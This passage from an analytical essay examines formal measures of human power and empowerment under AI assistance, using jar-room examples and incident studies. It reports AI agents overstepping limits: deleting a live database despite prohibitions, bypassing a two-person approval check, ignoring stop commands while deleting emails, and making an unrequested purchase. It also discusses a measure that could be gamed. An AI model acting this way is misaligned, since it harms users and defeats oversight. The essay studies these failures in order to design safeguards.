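where P is the population's power at each step, γ is the assistant's discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. The exponent η (eta) controls how much the assistant dislikes uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) how much it dislikes uncertainty. For one person, with η, ρ and the inequality weight ξ all equal to 1, each period adds a penalty of 2 to the minus power. The assistant tries to keep the discounted total low.

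In the room with sixteen jars, a person who stays unaided has 2 bits and a penalty of 0.25 per period. A person who depends on the assistant completely has 4 bits while it works, for a penalty of 0.0625, and 0 bits when it fails, for a penalty of 1. If the assistant is out of action for a fraction f of the time, dependence has the lower average penalty when

0.0625 × (1 − f) + f < 0.25

which means when f is below 20%. An assistant that is broken one day in six would therefore still prefer a completely dependent person to an unaided one.

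Doubling η to 2 squares the penalties and lowers the limit to about 6%. Heitzig and Potham used η = 1.1 in their simulation, which gives a limit of 18%.

Adding commands hardly changes the limit. With 1,024 commands it is 24.9%, and it can never exceed 25%, because the failed periods alone would then incur as large a penalty as staying unaided. This is a clear improvement on the earlier break-even calculation, in which enough commands could make up for an AI that almost never obeyed. How much the person can do when the AI fails matters more. If they can still reach two jars, dependence scores higher than staying unaided until the AI fails 43% of the time.

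The best option, missing from the comparison so far, is an assistant that helps while keeping the person in practice. A person with this assistant has a penalty of 0.0625 while the AI works and 0.25 when it fails, so they do at least as well as the other two at any failure rate. In the previous section, an assistant gained 0.007 bits by fetching everything itself instead of leaving the four nearby jars to the person. An expected failure rate above about 0.04% removes that advantage, so the assistant leaves those jars to the person. The failure allowance therefore protects strongly against dependence when the AI can help without causing it, but only weakly when the only alternative is no help at all.

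Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate per step greater than 1 − γ, which is 1% when γ = 0.99. If failure is permanent, a rate of exactly 1% makes the AI unavailable for about half of the discounted future. This is well over the 20% limit, so the assistant would prefer the person to stay unaided. If failures are temporary, the same rate may have very little effect. An assistant that works for 100 steps on average between failures reaches the limit only if each repair takes 25 steps, so the rate gives almost no protection when outages are brief.

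The paper's appendix also allows for corruption, in which the assistant starts working to reduce human power. The assistant's world model includes a marker for whether the assistant is corrupt. P changes sign while the assistant is corrupt, so that it tries to lower people's power. L changes sign at the moment of corruption, so that the assistant, while still uncorrupted, should count what follows as a loss.

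Taken literally, the second change would make the assistant rate its own corruption as an improvement. With γ = 0.99, the sum has a total weight of 100, so a future with 4 bits of power at every step has an L of −2.6 bits. A corrupt future with no power has an L of −6.6 bits, which the sign change turns into +6.6 bits. Dividing the sum by its total weight fixes this, giving an L of 4 bits for the first future and 0 for the corrupt one.

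The man who handed over his affairs scores 7.12 bits, assuming he can take back control of three decisions whenever the AI fails. If he has forgotten how, his score falls to 4.3 bits, which is still more than the 3 bits he would have if he had never used the AI.

### Assuming the worst about everything uncommitted

The pessimistic assumption in the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure affects only how the person plans. The formula for the person's estimate of success takes a minimum over the actions the assistant hasn't ruled out. A separate formula calculates the person's power from what the assistant would actually do.

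Suppose an assistant always brings the jar a person names but has never committed to doing so. The worst it could do is ignore requests, since it can't interfere with the person's own reaching. Someone who wants a nearby jar reaches for it. Someone who wants a distant jar expects every action to fail, so they choose at random among the four reaches and sixteen requests. They make the right request one time in twenty. The person's power is therefore log₂(4 + 12 × (1/20)²) = 2.01 bits. If the assistant commits to bringing whatever the person names, power rises to 4 bits, even though the assistant behaves as it did before.

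The stricter commitment rule in the table uses the worst case for the score as well as for the person's plans. Suppose a person can reach a high shelf only by climbing a wobbly stool, which works 30% of the time. The assistant holds the stool steady without having promised to, which raises the success rate to 90%. The person climbs either way. The published measure gives a 90% chance of success, and the strict rule gives 30%.

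The strict rule takes the worst-case score suggested earlier for Pettit's condition and applies it to an AI. The programmer's empowerment is 2 bits, because at worst the assistant writes nothing useful and she can still write four programs herself. The man's empowerment is 0 bits, less than he would have without an AI, because at worst the AI ignores his instructions and overrides his own decisions. His capability-based power could be as low as minus infinity if the AI did the opposite of whatever he asked.

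Telling an AI not to do something does not guarantee that it won't. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents from two public databases. In one incident, a founder had repeatedly told a coding agent from Replit to make no changes, but it deleted his company's live database. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent treats a written prohibition as one request to weigh against others.

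Technical limits are stronger, but they can fail too. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. Its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed this check and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

As with human helpers, the strict rule is too harsh. A programmer who gets a good program nineteen times in twenty has clearly gained something, even without a guarantee. The rule is also too lenient in one respect, because an assistant that has promised everything can still fail, for example in a power cut, and a modeller would need to allow for that.

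### Foreseeing and stopping

The stopping rule fits the evidence on what people lacked when AI systems went wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. In 81, users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In another 60, users or others could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and in 54 of these the AI was working largely on its own. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. An email agent began deleting a woman's inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone but had to run to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

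They found that users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, and that few products offered them. An off switch gives the man with ten decisions two options, or 1 bit, since the AI either makes all ten decisions its own way or changes none of them. If he could hold back each decision separately, he would have 1,024 options, or 10 bits. Giving instructions would allow him even more options if some decisions had more than two possible answers.

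The person must also have time to use a control. Suppose an AI will delete a file unless the person stops it, deletion takes nine seconds, and the person glances at the screen once a minute, so they have a 15% chance of seeing it happen. If they always stop it when they see it, their capability-based power over the file is log₂(1 + 0.15²) = 0.03 bits. An AI that waits for an answer before deleting anything would give them 1 bit.

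These incidents can't show how common such failures are, because the databases contain only cases that became public and probably over-represent severe ones. The more autonomous systems are also mostly newer, so differences between them and simpler systems may partly reflect what companies were selling and what journalists chose to cover. The study also can't show how often the existing controls worked, because it includes only failures.

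Users may find it harder to foresee a problem than to stop it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, then asked 73 experienced users about them. Participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. People who hadn't experienced a failure but considered it plausible thought it less noticeable than did people who had experienced it. The study collected opinions and didn't test what people notice, but its results suggest that a modeller shouldn't assume users will catch the most severe failures.

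Close supervision also takes time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user as saying that they had to watch an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. If the modeller scores only that task and not the whole day, a person could get a high score under the stopping rule despite having less time for everything else.

The rule is too strict when someone makes a choice beforehand. A patient under anaesthetic can't stop an operation, but they chose whether to have it. A prosthetic hand may tighten its grip on a slipping glass faster than its wearer can react, and she probably wouldn't want a veto. A better rule would count an effect as a person's own if they could foresee it and refuse it before it began, even if they couldn't stop it afterwards. This would count the operation and the tightened grip, but not the AI's decisions about the man's affairs. He could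 have refused to hand his affairs over, but he couldn't foresee what the AI would decide.

### Reporting both scores

The two-score rule detects the loss that the request rule misses, because the unaided score falls when a person gets out of practice. It also gives the prosthetic arm full credit in the aided score and records what its wearer can do without it.

Two scores can make it difficult to choose between AI assistants. Suppose one coding assistant leaves a programmer with 2 bits when working alone and 6 bits with the assistant after a year, and another leaves her with 3 and 5. The second is better for her if she often has to work alone, but the scores don't show how often she will.

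A designer could let the assistant raise a person's aided score only as long as their unaided score doesn't fall. Heitzig and Potham mention using their own measure this way, for example by letting an AI pursue some other aim on the condition that long-term human power never drops, or never drops below its starting level. They warn that such a problem might have no solution. A fixed minimum for the unaided score would certainly be impossible to maintain for somebody with a progressive illness, whose abilities will decline whatever the assistant does. A fairer minimum would be the unaided score the person would have had by then if they had never used the assistant, although this is harder to estimate.

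Two scores still don't show who is making the decisions, because the man has 3 and 10 bits whether he directs the AI every day or ignores it. For an AI that acts on broad requests, the stopping rule's 2 bits are a useful third figure. Otherwise, the two-score rule has the least serious fault of the six, because it leaves open a choice that is hidden in the others.

### What could be measured in deployed systems

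The unaided score requires a test without the AI. The woman could try the eight kitchen tasks with her prosthetic arm switched off, and the programmer could solve a new problem without her assistant. The man could work through a simulated month of decisions, which would be safer than risking a missed insurance renewal. Testing people immediately and again a week later would help distinguish a lost skill from a lapse of attention, since attention should return sooner.

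Detecting small changes requires many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after. Planned withdrawals could supply some of these examinations, and outages could supply others at no extra cost.

For the stopping rule, Wang and colleagues propose testing the same AI model on the same task with different system setups, and asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. In one of their incidents, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent with permission only to report prices would have produced a list. They also note that neither database records how many actions an agent took after the last human input or whether anyone could reverse the result, though companies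 could log both.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also turn their two figures from usage records into a minimum score. Let p be the share of sessions in which users get what they are after, and q the chance that a session would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list of possible goals. Goal revelation, or what an observer learns about the user's goal, is then at least

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

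Empowerment is at least as large as goal revelation, so this is a lower bound on both. The formula works even when one outcome satisfies several goals, and it doesn't require guessing how users would have behaved with different goals.

If an assistant brings the right jar 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, p is 0.9, q is 1/16, and the minimum is 3.1 bits. Lost skills can also show up in logs from outages. If people want each jar equally often and can reach four of them, they succeed a quarter of the time during an outage, and the minimum is 0.26 bits. If they can reach only one, they do no better than chance, and the minimum is 0. Although 0.26 bits is far below their true unaided score of 2 bits, the drop from 0.26 to 0 would still show that something had changed.

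The method needs a record of what each user wanted and whether they got it. This is straightforward when somebody asks for jar nine, but much harder when somebody says "look after my affairs", because the log contains no goal specific enough to check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that the result depends on the list of goals and how the analyst divides the logs into sessions.

They warn against training a system on this figure, because rewarding a system for how it scores on a measure corrupts the measure. For example, with sixteen possible goals, an assistant that never gives users what they want but always satisfies eight other goals has p = 0 and q = ½, so the formula gives a minimum of 1 bit. The result is above zero because an observer can learn from whatever the assistant delivers that the user didn't want it.
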